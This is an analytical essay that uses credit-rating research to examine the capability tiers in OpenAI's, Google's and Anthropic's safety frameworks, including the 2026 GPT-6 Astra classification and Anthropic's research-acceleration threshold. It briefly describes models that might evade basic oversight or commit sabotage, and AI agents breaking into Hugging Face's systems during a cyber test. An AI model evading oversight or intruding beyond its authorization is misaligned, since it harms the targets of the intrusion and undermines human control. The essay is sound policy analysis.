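# What credit rating research implies for tiered capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks

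## How credit ratings and AI capability tiers work

A credit rating is a letter grade that expresses an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Agencies rate companies, banks, cities and national governments. Lenders and regulators use the ratings to make decisions, and some contracts include terms that depend on them. Since 2023 the leading AI developers have built similar systems, which sort their models into a few ordered tiers based on a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model enters a higher tier. Each tier calls for safeguards, which are the security, deployment and monitoring measures that the developer should have in place for models at that tier.

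John Moody published the first bond ratings, of American railroads, in 1909, and economists have since had a long record of grades and defaults to study. AI capability tiers are about three years old and have almost no record. Research on credit ratings may help the people who design or judge these tiers. But that research was about borrowers, so most of the lessons for AI are inferences, and they hold only to the extent that the two systems are alike.

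### What a credit rating claims

S&P Global Ratings, Moody's and Fitch issue most of the world's credit ratings. What they offer is an ordering. When an agency grades one company A and another BB, it asserts that the BB company is more likely to default, that is, to miss a payment or otherwise break its terms with lenders, over the same stretch of time. It does not commit itself to a number. Write p(g, t) for the share of borrowers in grade g that default in the year after date t. The agency's claim is then

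p(AAA, t) ≤ p(AA, t) ≤ p(A, t) ≤ p(BBB, t) ≤ …

for any date t, give or take chance. Nothing in the claim fixes p(BBB, t) itself, which is usually higher in a recession than in a boom. Moody's grades also take in how much lenders would recover after a default, so strictly speaking they order expected losses.

A continuous estimate, such as a 1.3 percent chance of default within a year, given with its uncertainty, would give a lender more information than a letter grade. Some banks and data firms compute such estimates from company accounts and share prices. But a letter grade is easier to remember and to write into a contract. It is also easy to check by counting how many of the borrowers who held each grade on a past date defaulted over the next few years.

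S&P's ratings run from AAA through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC and C to D, which is for borrowers already in default. Ratings from AA to CCC can also carry a plus or minus. Each step on the resulting scale, such as from BBB to BBB-minus, is called a notch, and there are about twenty notches above default. Moody's uses different symbols in much the same order, such as Baa3 where S&P uses BBB-minus.

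The investment-grade line falls between BBB-minus and BB-plus, which are one notch apart. Many funds are allowed to buy only bonds rated above the line, many regulators require banks and insurers to hold more capital against bonds below it, and some loan contracts give lenders new rights when a borrower's rating falls below it. A small change in risk near the line can therefore have large consequences, which people in finance call a cliff effect.

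Between grade changes, a rating agency can issue milder signals. An outlook (positive, negative, stable or developing) gives the likely direction of the grade over the next year or two. Watch status is a more urgent public notice that the grade may soon change, usually because of an event, such as a takeover bid, whose effect the analysts need weeks or months to work out. Neither signal changes the grade, so neither triggers a rule based on the grade.

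A lead analyst studies a borrower's accounts, talks to its managers, who may share information that the public does not have, and recommends a grade. A committee of analysts then debates the recommendation and decides the rating by vote. The borrower normally learns the result shortly before publication and can correct factual errors or appeal with new evidence. Analysts keep following the borrower for as long as the rating stands.

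Until around 1970, investors paid for credit ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. The large agencies then moved to the issuer-pays model, in which the borrower pays for its own rating. The worry is that agencies will inflate grades to please their customers, and critics usually point to the high grades that agencies gave mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

### The tiers of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

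OpenAI has the system closest to a rating scale. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while Critical capability opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a High model gives a novice real help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A Critical model lets an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle with no human involved.

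The tier determines when safeguards have to be ready. For a High model, OpenAI requires them before release, along with security controls during development. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what the Critical safeguards would be. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels used in an earlier edition because they played no operational part in the process, which leaves three classes for each capability: below High, High and Critical. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. That document keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

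Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies more on single thresholds than on a ladder. It contains five Critical Capability Levels. To set one, Google's staff trace a path by which a model could cause severe harm and identify the minimum set of abilities the model would need, assuming that no one takes measures against the danger. Weapons (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear), cyberattacks and harmful manipulation have one level each, though Google calls the manipulation level exploratory. The other two levels concern machine learning research. A model reaches the lower one when its use has pushed AI progress substantially above historical rates, and the higher one when it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

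For each of these levels, Google recommends how well to protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to copy, using a scale from the research organization RAND. It recommends slightly more than RAND's level 2 for the weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds, level 3 for accelerated research and level 4 for automated research. These recommendations are for the whole field, and Google may accept less protection for its own models, for instance if comparable models from other developers are no better protected, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

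In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels below its Critical Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but not severe. There are two so far, one for the same kinds of weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second when it can understand its own circumstances and get around basic oversight well enough that, without added measures, Google could not rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. A model at a tracked or critical level undergoes an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, but only a model at a critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. In rating terms, Google has added a grade below an existing one, with lighter consequences.

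Google also sets alert thresholds to flag when a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google looks more closely at how near it is to the critical level. Google may then add safeguards or, if the model still seems far from that level, raise the alert threshold. Alert thresholds serve some of the same purpose as watch status, but they are meant to start an analysis inside the company rather than warn the public.

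Anthropic began with the simplest tiers and has moved furthest from them. Its first policy, in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a term that covered both models and their safeguards. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the later changes. In October 2024 the company restricted the term to groups of safeguards and defined capability thresholds separately. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each next level in advance, saying that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". In February 2026 it completely rewrote the policy as version 3, partly because it had come to find fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models.

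What replaced the ladder is a table of four thresholds. In version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, they are:

- significant help to people with basic technical training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- the ability to stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop novel weapons of that sort;
- AI systems that people rely on heavily, with access to sensitive assets and enough capacity for subterfuge that sabotage with catastrophic consequences is plausible;
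- the ability to automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the industry, it mainly recommends a strong argument that a given sort of harm is unlikely, a standard it does not promise to meet unilaterally. Anthropic still uses the term ASL-3 for protections it already maintains, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests and controls against theft of the weights. One of the two weapons thresholds is still higher than the other. The sabotage threshold doesn't fit this ranking because it depends on how people use a system as well as on what the system can do, so the same model could be past it in one setting but not in another.

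Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report, in which it discusses whether it believes it has crossed any of the thresholds.

### One model from test to tier to safeguards

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, went through the whole process publicly. The process starts with automated tests. Each has an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask experts to study it further. It also reviews a report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then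 makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. Credit rating agencies also combine scores, a committee and judgment, but everyone involved in OpenAI's process works for or oversees the company that wants to release the model.

In biology the tests for High concern laboratory troubleshooting, since OpenAI supposes that practical know-how is a main obstacle for a novice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results:

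| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, partly with images (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge that is hard to look up (60 questions) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

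The last column is included because Astra is trained to refuse some of the questions, and a refusal hides what the model knows. Judged by that column, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High. The classification is open to doubt, because whether Astra passed the tacit-knowledge threshold depends on how refusals are counted, and OpenAI thinks two of the three tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI called the classification precautionary and said that laboratory studies with human participants might change it.

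Four other tests, which cover biological design, bear on the Critical threshold, and Astra fell short on all of them by widely varying margins. It scored 0.528 against an indicative threshold of 0.600 on predicting how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy will package. On a test about which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, its best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI said that setting thresholds for its three newest tests was difficult, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

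For cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI announced on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra. The announcement came a few days after unexpectedly strong internal results. Earlier models had been rated High. The announcement resembles a credit rating agency's watch notice, because the public learned that the tier might change while the assessment was still under way. OpenAI did not make this comparison, and the two differ in their immediate effects. Most rules and contracts stay the same when an agency puts a bond on watch, whereas OpenAI immediately tightened its controls, paused internal work with Astra that did not meet them, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

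OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how work was disrupted while Astra's tier was undecided. Eleven days after the notice, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold while staff moved them into more secure environments. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work. Its largest planned training run was also on hold, partly because of Astra's possible tier and partly because OpenAI was still repairing weaknesses exposed earlier that summer, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

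OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the designation on September 1. A model counts as Critical if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Astra's score of 100 percent on a public benchmark of known browser flaws was weak evidence, because it had probably seen some of the material in training. Trials under expert supervision gave stronger evidence. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version of a widely used browser that turned out to lack some of its normal defenses, and 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It successfully attacked a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

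The security firm Irregular, an outside tester, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, while the previous model had solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition refers to "many" systems, and a stricter reader might have required more than one browser and one operating system. OpenAI chose the higher tier despite this doubt.

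OpenAI therefore classifies Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. In self-improvement, Astra solved 78 percent of a set of real research bugs but still missed the indicative threshold. OpenAI kept the existing High safeguards for biology. For cybersecurity, it trained the model to resist manipulation better, and Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of adversarial tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first and added monitoring that can stop the model if it takes unauthorized actions.

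OpenAI did not quite follow its 2025 framework, which prescribes halting development at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards. It held back work that fell short of its new controls, continued smaller training runs under stricter ones, and restarted the large run on August 28. It announced the tier four days later, when it already judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

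### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

| Feature | Credit ratings | AI capability tiers | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the label | An order of default risk | A dangerous ability, measured before safeguards | In part |
| Number of classes | About twenty steps on one scale | Two or three for each capability | Yes, but AI tiers are much coarser |
| Way of deciding | Analysts recommend, a committee votes | Staff test, a committee or officer reviews, executives decide | Yes, in form |
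| Early warning | Outlooks and watch status | Alert thresholds, occasional public notices | Loosely |
| Consequences of crossing a line | Capital rules, fund mandates, loan terms | Security, access limits, paused training | Yes |
| Who assigns the label | An outside agency that the borrower pays | Mostly the developer itself | No; the AI conflict of interest is more direct |
| Outcomes to check against | Thousands of defaults | Almost none | No |
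| Independent second opinion | Bond and share prices, every trading day | Benchmarks and some outside testers | Barely |
| Direction of movement | Up and down | Nearly all upward | No |
| Stability of the scale | Same letters and order for decades | Definitions revised within months | No |

A credit rating takes into account whatever protects the lender, such as the borrower's cash reserves or a parent company's support, whereas a capability tier deliberately leaves safeguards out. OpenAI tries to test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. Default risk is more like the danger that remains once safeguards are in place. Developers assess and describe that danger, but none of the three grades it. A Critical model with strong safeguards could be less dangerous than a High model with weak ones,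 and the tiers alone would not show this.

The biggest weakness of the comparison is that AI tiers have few outcomes to check them against. If an agency's BBB borrowers default more often than its BB borrowers, the agency and its critics will find out. AI thresholds describe harms that developers hope will never happen. The Hugging Face break-in is among the few real events that bear on a tier, and it fell far short of severe harm as OpenAI defines it. AI tiers also have no counterpart to the bond market, where investors who disagree with an agency can sell, and the price reflects their disagreement the same day. If a developer sets its High threshold in the wrong place, no routine feedback will correct it.

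AI developers still mostly assign their own capability tiers, though outside scrutiny is growing. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Anthropic requires an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model past its research-automation threshold and the public version omits important information. Neither arrangement lets outsiders choose the tier.

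A rated company exists for decades, and its grade can fall in a bad year and recover in a good one. An AI tier, by contrast, belongs to a model that will probably have a successor within months, so most movement comes from new models entering at a higher tier than the ones they replace. A single model's capability seldom falls, but the model can become more dangerous after its release as users find better ways to draw out its abilities. For that reason, OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

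Developers can relax the requirements attached to a tier. In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication, the point at which a model could copy itself and acquire resources, into a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it no longer thought this level of ability called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI may relax a tier's requirements if another developer releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, subject to conditions that include publicly acknowledging the change. Anthropic also reworded its research-automation threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and its threshold for novel weapons in May. Credit researchers can compare a BBB borrower from 1990 with one from 2020, at least roughly, but anyone comparing AI tiers over time would first have to check whether the definitions still meant the same thing.

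These differences limit what credit research can settle, but it can still address whether coarse AI tiers lose information that matters and whether they lag. Information matters if it would change a decision about safeguards. Astra and its predecessor were both rated High in biology and scored almost the same on the gene-therapy virus test, at 0.528 and 0.529, so on that evidence giving them the same label loses no information that matters. A later model at 0.599 would also be rated High, but the people responsible for its safeguards would surely want to know how close it was to the next tier.

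Lag is the time between a change in risk and the resulting change in grade. In credit, a late change can leave a grade too high or too low, since some borrowers are improving while others get worse. In AI, where capability mostly rises, a late change of tier will nearly always leave a model with too few safeguards. Twenty-five days passed between OpenAI's notice about Astra and the designation, and the company used that time to tighten its controls. The lag began earlier, when Astra first gained the relevant capabilities during training, but OpenAI has not given that date.

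## How many tiers to use and what grouping loses

A tier replaces a model's exact position on a risk scale with a range, so anyone who sees only the label has to treat all models in that range alike. How much this loss of detail matters depends on the number of tiers, where their boundaries fall, how well anyone can measure the models, and what people use the label for.

### How much information a few tiers keep

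Suppose a capability score runs from 0 to 1 and models lie evenly along it. The variance of the score, meaning its average squared distance from the mean, is then 1/12. Now cut the scale into K tiers of equal width, and let a reader who knows only a model's tier guess the midpoint. Each tier has width 1/K, so the true scores vary around the guess with a variance of (1/K)²/12. Dividing this by the original 1/12 gives the share of the variance that the reader has lost:

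share lost = 1/K²

share kept = 1 − 1/K²

| Number of tiers | Share of variance kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 88.9% |
| 4 | 93.8% |
| 10 | 99% |
| 20 | 99.75% |

The first few tiers recover most of the variance. Going from one tier to two recovers three quarters of it, while going from four to twenty recovers only another six percentage points. If AI risk followed this pattern, OpenAI's three classes would keep almost 90 percent of the variance, and there would be little reason to copy the twenty or so steps of a credit rating scale.

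### Skewed risk and the open top tier

Risk is rarely spread so evenly. Most borrowers have a very small chance of default and a few have a large one, and the harm that AI models could do is probably distributed similarly. The exponential distribution, in which low values are common and high values become steadily rarer, is a convenient approximation. Two tiers split at the median keep 48 percent of its variance, compared with 75 percent when risk is spread evenly. Four tiers with a quarter of the models in each keep 74 percent, compared with 94 percent.

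Moving the boundary helps. A single cut at the value t keeps a share t²/(eᵗ − 1) of the variance, and that share peaks at about 65 percent when t ≈ 1.59. Only a fifth of the models lie above that point. So when risk is skewed and there is only one threshold, the best place for it is well up the scale, and even there grouping loses about a third of the variance.

Nearly all of the loss is in the top tier. In an exponential distribution, the values above any given point have the same variance as the whole distribution. A top tier holding the highest quarter of models therefore loses a quarter of the total variance, no matter how many tiers are below it or where their boundaries fall. Distributions with heavier tails, such as those statisticians fit to deaths in wars, can have infinite variance, in which case any finite number of tiers leaves an infinite amount of it in the top one.

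Credit ratings lose less information through grouping because a default probability cannot exceed 100 percent and the scale stops at default. AI capability has no such limit. OpenAI's Critical tier for cybersecurity includes GPT-6 Astra, which needed more than a day to build an attack on one browser, and would also include a successor that could do the same to every browser in a minute.

### When two tiers are enough

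Variance is a sensible measure for a reader who wants to know the score itself, such as an investor pricing a bond, but it can mislead a reader with only one decision to make.

Suppose safeguards on a model with risk x prevent harm worth x but impose a burden of c. The right policy is to apply them whenever x is greater than c. Two tiers with a boundary exactly at c lead to the same action as the exact score for every model, so grouping loses nothing that matters to this decision, even though it discards a quarter or more of the variance.

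Other users of the same label can fare much worse. Keep the even spread from 0 to 1, put the boundary at 0.5, and consider users whose safeguards cost different amounts. The exact score has some value to each of them, namely how much better they do with it than with no information about the model. The label keeps part of that value:

| User's own cutoff | Share of the exact score's value that the label keeps |
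|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 94% |
| 0.7 | 56% |
| 0.75 or higher | 0% |

The average model in the upper tier scores 0.75, so a user with a cutoff of 0.7 will protect against every model in that tier, including those between 0.5 and 0.7 for which protection isn't worthwhile. A user with a cutoff of 0.8 will protect against none of them, just as they would have without the label. Users with cutoffs below 0.5 face the mirror image of these losses.

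A pension fund that may buy only investment-grade bonds has one cutoff, so it needs two tiers for compliance. A bank that sets an interest rate for each borrower effectively has a cutoff for every rate it might charge. This is one reason credit scales have grown so long. K tiers can serve K − 1 cutoffs perfectly. Every user whose cutoff lies elsewhere bears a loss, and the designer may never hear about it.

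### Tiers finer than the measurement

So far the score has been exact. Real tests have errors, and narrow tiers turn those errors into wrong labels. Let the error follow the usual bell curve with standard deviation σ, and let the true scores lie evenly across a tier somewhere in the middle of the scale. The chance that a test puts a model in the wrong tier depends on how wide the tier is compared with σ:

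| Width of the tier | Chance of a wrong tier |
|---|---|
| 10σ | 8% |
| 4σ | 20% |
| 2σ | 39% |
| 1σ | 63% |
| 0.5σ | 80% |

Extra tiers add little information. If a test captures 90 percent of the variance in true risk, four equal tiers capture about 84 percent and twenty capture just under 90, which is the limit for any number of tiers. Finer labels do tell a reader slightly more if the reader knows the size of the test's error. But extra tiers cause problems when each has its own safeguards, because random error then switches safeguards on and off.

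Astra scored 63 percent on OpenAI's 60-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge. Chance in the choice of questions alone gives that score a standard error of about 6 points. Tiers on that test would have to be about 25 points wide to keep wrong labels down to one in five, which leaves room for four tiers between 0 and 100. A test with 322 questions, like OpenAI's virology test, has a standard error of about 3 points and could support nine. Scoring choices can shift a result more than sampling error does. Counting refusals as successes raised Astra's score on the tacit-knowledge test from 63 to 90 percent, a change larger than the width of a 25-point tier.

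In *Risk Tiers*, their report on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) also hold that a tier system requires risk managers to measure risk precisely enough to place each system in a tier. They consider the error bars on estimates of some AI risks unacceptably large, and for those risks they would build tiers from descriptions of harmful scenarios. That avoids false precision, but someone must still decide which description a model fits, and reasonable people may reach different answers, just as two test runs can give different results.

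### What happened when Moody's split its grades

Whether coarse grades hide information that people would use is partly an empirical question, and in 1982 Moody's provided something close to an experiment. It expanded its scale, which ran from Aaa to C, from nine grades to nineteen by splitting each of the five grades from Aa to B into three. A company formerly graded A, for example, became A1, A2 or A3.

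Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, used Moody's refinement to separate the effect of ratings from the effect of news about the borrowers. An ordinary downgrade usually comes just after something bad has happened to the company, so nobody can tell whether investors are reacting to the downgrade or to the bad news. When Moody's made the refinement, nothing fundamental had changed in the borrowers' risks, and it regraded all the bonds at once without advance notice. Such cases are scarce, and Mora and Aintablian (2006), who studied a different change in rating rules in *A Fabricated Ceiling?*, knew of no other paper that had isolated rating information in this way.

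Prices moved in response to the new numbers, so investors had not already known everything in them. When a new grade was better than investors expected, the company's bonds rose and its shares fell, and when it was worse, the reverse happened. The value of the company as a whole did not change.

Good news about a company's credit can hurt its shareholders, as a small example shows. A company owes lenders 80 and will be worth either 60 or 140 next year, with equal odds. Lenders will get 60 or 80, an average of 70, and shareholders will get what is left, 0 or 60, an average of 30. A finer grade then shows that the company is steadier than investors thought and will be worth either 80 or 120, again with equal odds. Lenders will now get 80 for certain, and shareholders will get 0 or 40, an average of 20. The company's average value is still 100, but 10 of it has passed from shareholders to lenders.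 Kliger and Sarig's results fit this pattern, which suggests that investors learned about risk from the new grades but little about expected profits.

Tang (2009), in *Information Asymmetry and Firms' Credit Market Access*, followed the same companies for longer. Companies placed in the better part of their old grade later borrowed more cheaply, issued more debt, invested more and grew faster than those placed in the worse part. The nine-grade scale had therefore hidden differences that affected companies' investment. But because Tang compared the two groups with each other, the results cannot show that finer grades raised investment overall. Money may just have moved from weaker companies to stronger ones within each old grade.

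The lesson that carries over best to AI is that finer labels can convey private information. Moody's analysts had information that investors lacked, and nine letter grades conveyed only part of it. AI developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, so finer tiers could inform outsiders in the same way. It is much less certain that they would change anyone's behavior, because thousands of investors could trade on an A1 rating and no comparable group acts on an AI tier. No one has run a version of the 1982 experiment on AI tiers, and there are still too few models for a good one.

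### Two kinds of risk on one scale

Adding grades cannot fix a scale that mixes different things. In *Credit Ratings and Credit Risk*, Hilscher and Wilson (2017) found that a simple statistical model using only public accounting and stock market data predicted corporate failure better than credit ratings did. This may be partly because ratings are coarse and agencies are slow to change them. But Hilscher and Wilson also found that ratings are strongly related to a company's tendency to fail at the same time as many others.

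Two borrowers can match on one of these properties and differ on the other. Suppose one borrower has a 2 percent chance of default every year. Another has a 0.5 percent chance in normal years and an 8 percent chance in recessions, and one year in five is a recession. Its average is also 2 percent (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 8). A bank with many loans should prefer the steady borrower, since the other will tend to default when the rest of the bank's loans are also going bad. An agency that gives both borrowers the same grade misleads the bank about recessions, but giving the recession-prone borrower a lower grade misleads anyone who reads grades as a ranking of default probability. The agency would need a second scale to convey both properties, however many grades the first one had.

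AI developers have already taken part of this advice by rating biology, cybersecurity and AI research separately. Within each area, the tiers still combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Caputo and colleagues would classify systems by expected harm, using both likelihood and severity. In their illustration, an 85 percent chance of relatively insignificant harm and a 1 percent chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, but raising those chances to 95 and 5 percent might make both unacceptable. Under such a grid, the release decision is the same for the two acceptable systems, but they probably need different safeguards. Frequent small harms call for good filters and customer support, while a rare disaster calls for tight control over who has access.

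The gap between two models can depend on which test is used. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a 2026 commentary, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one known as Model 2. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on an index that combines many benchmarks, which is about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 50.3 percent. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal research and neglected its other skills. A tier based on the general index would barely distinguish the two models, though their gap on research work could matter a great deal for a threshold about automating research.

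### Why coarse grades might be better

Because coarse grades can lose so much information, economists have wondered why agencies keep them. One answer, supported by some evidence, is convenience. *The Value of Ratings* examines John Moody's original railroad grades of 1909. No regulation depended on these grades, and public information largely explained them. Even so, yields rose on bonds that Moody graded lower than their market prices implied, and graded bonds became cheaper to trade because the gap between buying and selling prices fell substantially. The crude public grades seem to have helped by giving buyers and sellers a common starting point.

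Another answer has to do with honesty. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed an expert who knows the truth and would like the listener to believe something slightly different. Suppose quality runs evenly from 0 to 1, and the expert always wants the listener to think that it is higher by an amount b. An exact scale cannot work. An expert who saw 0.60 would report 0.65, listeners would learn to discount the report, the expert would exaggerate more, and the numbers would lose their meaning. A coarse scale can survive because exaggerating by a whole grade would overshoot what the expert wants. In the standard version of the model, the largest number of grades that can hold up is the largest N for which

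2N(N − 1)b < 1.

A bias of 0.01 allows seven grades and a bias of 0.05 allows three. At 0.25 or more, there is a single grade, which conveys no information. Each grade is wider than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.05, the boundaries on a scale from 0 to 1 fall at about 0.13 and 0.47, so the highest grade covers more than half the scale.

Goel and Thakor (2015), in *Information Reliability and Welfare*, built a theory of credit ratings on this idea. Their rating agency cares about both borrowers, who want high grades, and investors, who want accurate ones. It would inflate a grade a little, but it prefers telling the truth to inflating a lot. With coarse grades, any lie would be a big one, so the agency tells the truth. They also show that competition between agencies can make grades coarser. Coarseness reduces welfare in their model, but it persists because the agency's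 conflict of interest would make finer grades unbelievable.

If the theory applies to AI, a developer that rates its own models would like the public to think them slightly safer than they are, so the bias runs the other way and the widest tier should be at the safe end. OpenAI's "Below High" tier is very wide, ranging from harmless models to ones just short of helping a novice make a weapon. This is only suggestive, since OpenAI gave a practical reason for not dividing that tier. The theory also implies that an assessor with less to gain could credibly use a finer scale, so the best number of tiers depends partly on who assigns them.

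Two further arguments for coarse scales depend on how those being graded respond. *Grading Exams* (Dubey and Geanakoplos, 2010) shows that students who care about their rank may work harder for letter grades than for exact marks, because a little more effort can lift them into a higher class. That argument may well backfire for AI, because developers have an incentive to land in the lower tier, and a slightly weaker test performance could put them there. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) considers voluntary certification. The maker of a mediocre product may refuse an exact score of 58 but accept a "pass", so a coarse scale can leave the public better informed because more makers take part. This seems closer to the position of AI developers, who largely choose what to disclose about their unreleased models.

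### What AI developers and experts have chosen

OpenAI's decision in 2025 to drop the "low" and "medium" tiers makes sense because neither tier triggered a safeguard, so OpenAI lost no information that it would have acted on. But a health ministry deciding when to stockpile vaccines might have its own cutoff somewhere in that range, and it could lose information it needs.

OpenAI reduced its number of tiers by removing labels that triggered nothing. Google increased its number in 2026 by adding Tracked Capability Levels, each of which has consequences of its own. Both changes follow the rule that a tier should exist only if it triggers something.

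Experts have not agreed on how many tiers to use. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 specialists in autumn 2024 to judge 98 statements, and 166 took part. Between 114 and 120 responded to each statement about the number of thresholds. They generally wanted different types of threshold for different purposes, such as closer scrutiny, extra safeguards or a halt to development. They were uncertain how many tiers each type should have, and several noted that the best number depends on context. Caputo and colleagues similarly say the number depends on society's tolerance for risk and the source of the danger, though they sketch a four-tier scale: acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable.

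If the number of tiers should match the number of decisions, we should expect people with different decisions in mind to disagree, so the disagreement in the survey doesn't mean it failed to find the right answer. An acknowledged limitation is that the survey included no question about whether thresholds are appropriate, and so may have implied that they are.

### An estimate of 1.97 and a threshold of 2

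The clearest example of lost information in an AI tier comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August and which covers its models up to July 15. One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarizes the wording then in force as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models to be improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

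Anthropic concluded in August that it had not reached this point. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into production and that AI had made research significantly faster. In the public text of the report, Anthropic described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2".

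METR was allowed to read a private version, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

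A reader who knew only that research was faster, but less than twice as fast, might guess the midpoint, 1.5. That is 0.47 below METR's figure of 1.97, when the largest possible error is 0.5. The label also doesn't show how uncertain it is. If the error in the 1.97 figure had a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true value was above 2 would be about 46 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for a company with an estimate of 1.2 and the same error. Both companies could truthfully say "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower the 46 percent somewhat, but not to anywhere near 0.4 percent.

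METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which METR calls an early warning threshold. The coarse label therefore hid how little time remained to prepare, which an early warning is meant to convey, but probably did not hide an impending catastrophe. Cotra reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra judged from METR's findings and the wording of the policy that the company had already crossed it.

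A reader outside the company could have anticipated some of this from other documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that material published with Anthropic's model releases that autumn gave an acceleration of at least 1.5 in one case and about 1.7 in another. The figures may not all measure the same thing, but each is more informative than "below 2", and a reader who saw only the tier would have seen no sign of any change between them.

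Anthropic could have informed its readers better by publishing the estimated acceleration and its uncertainty than by splitting the tier to add one for accelerations between 1.5 and 2. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3, about 45 percent of the cases placed in a tier that narrow would belong in another. The uncertainty may be even larger, since the estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions.

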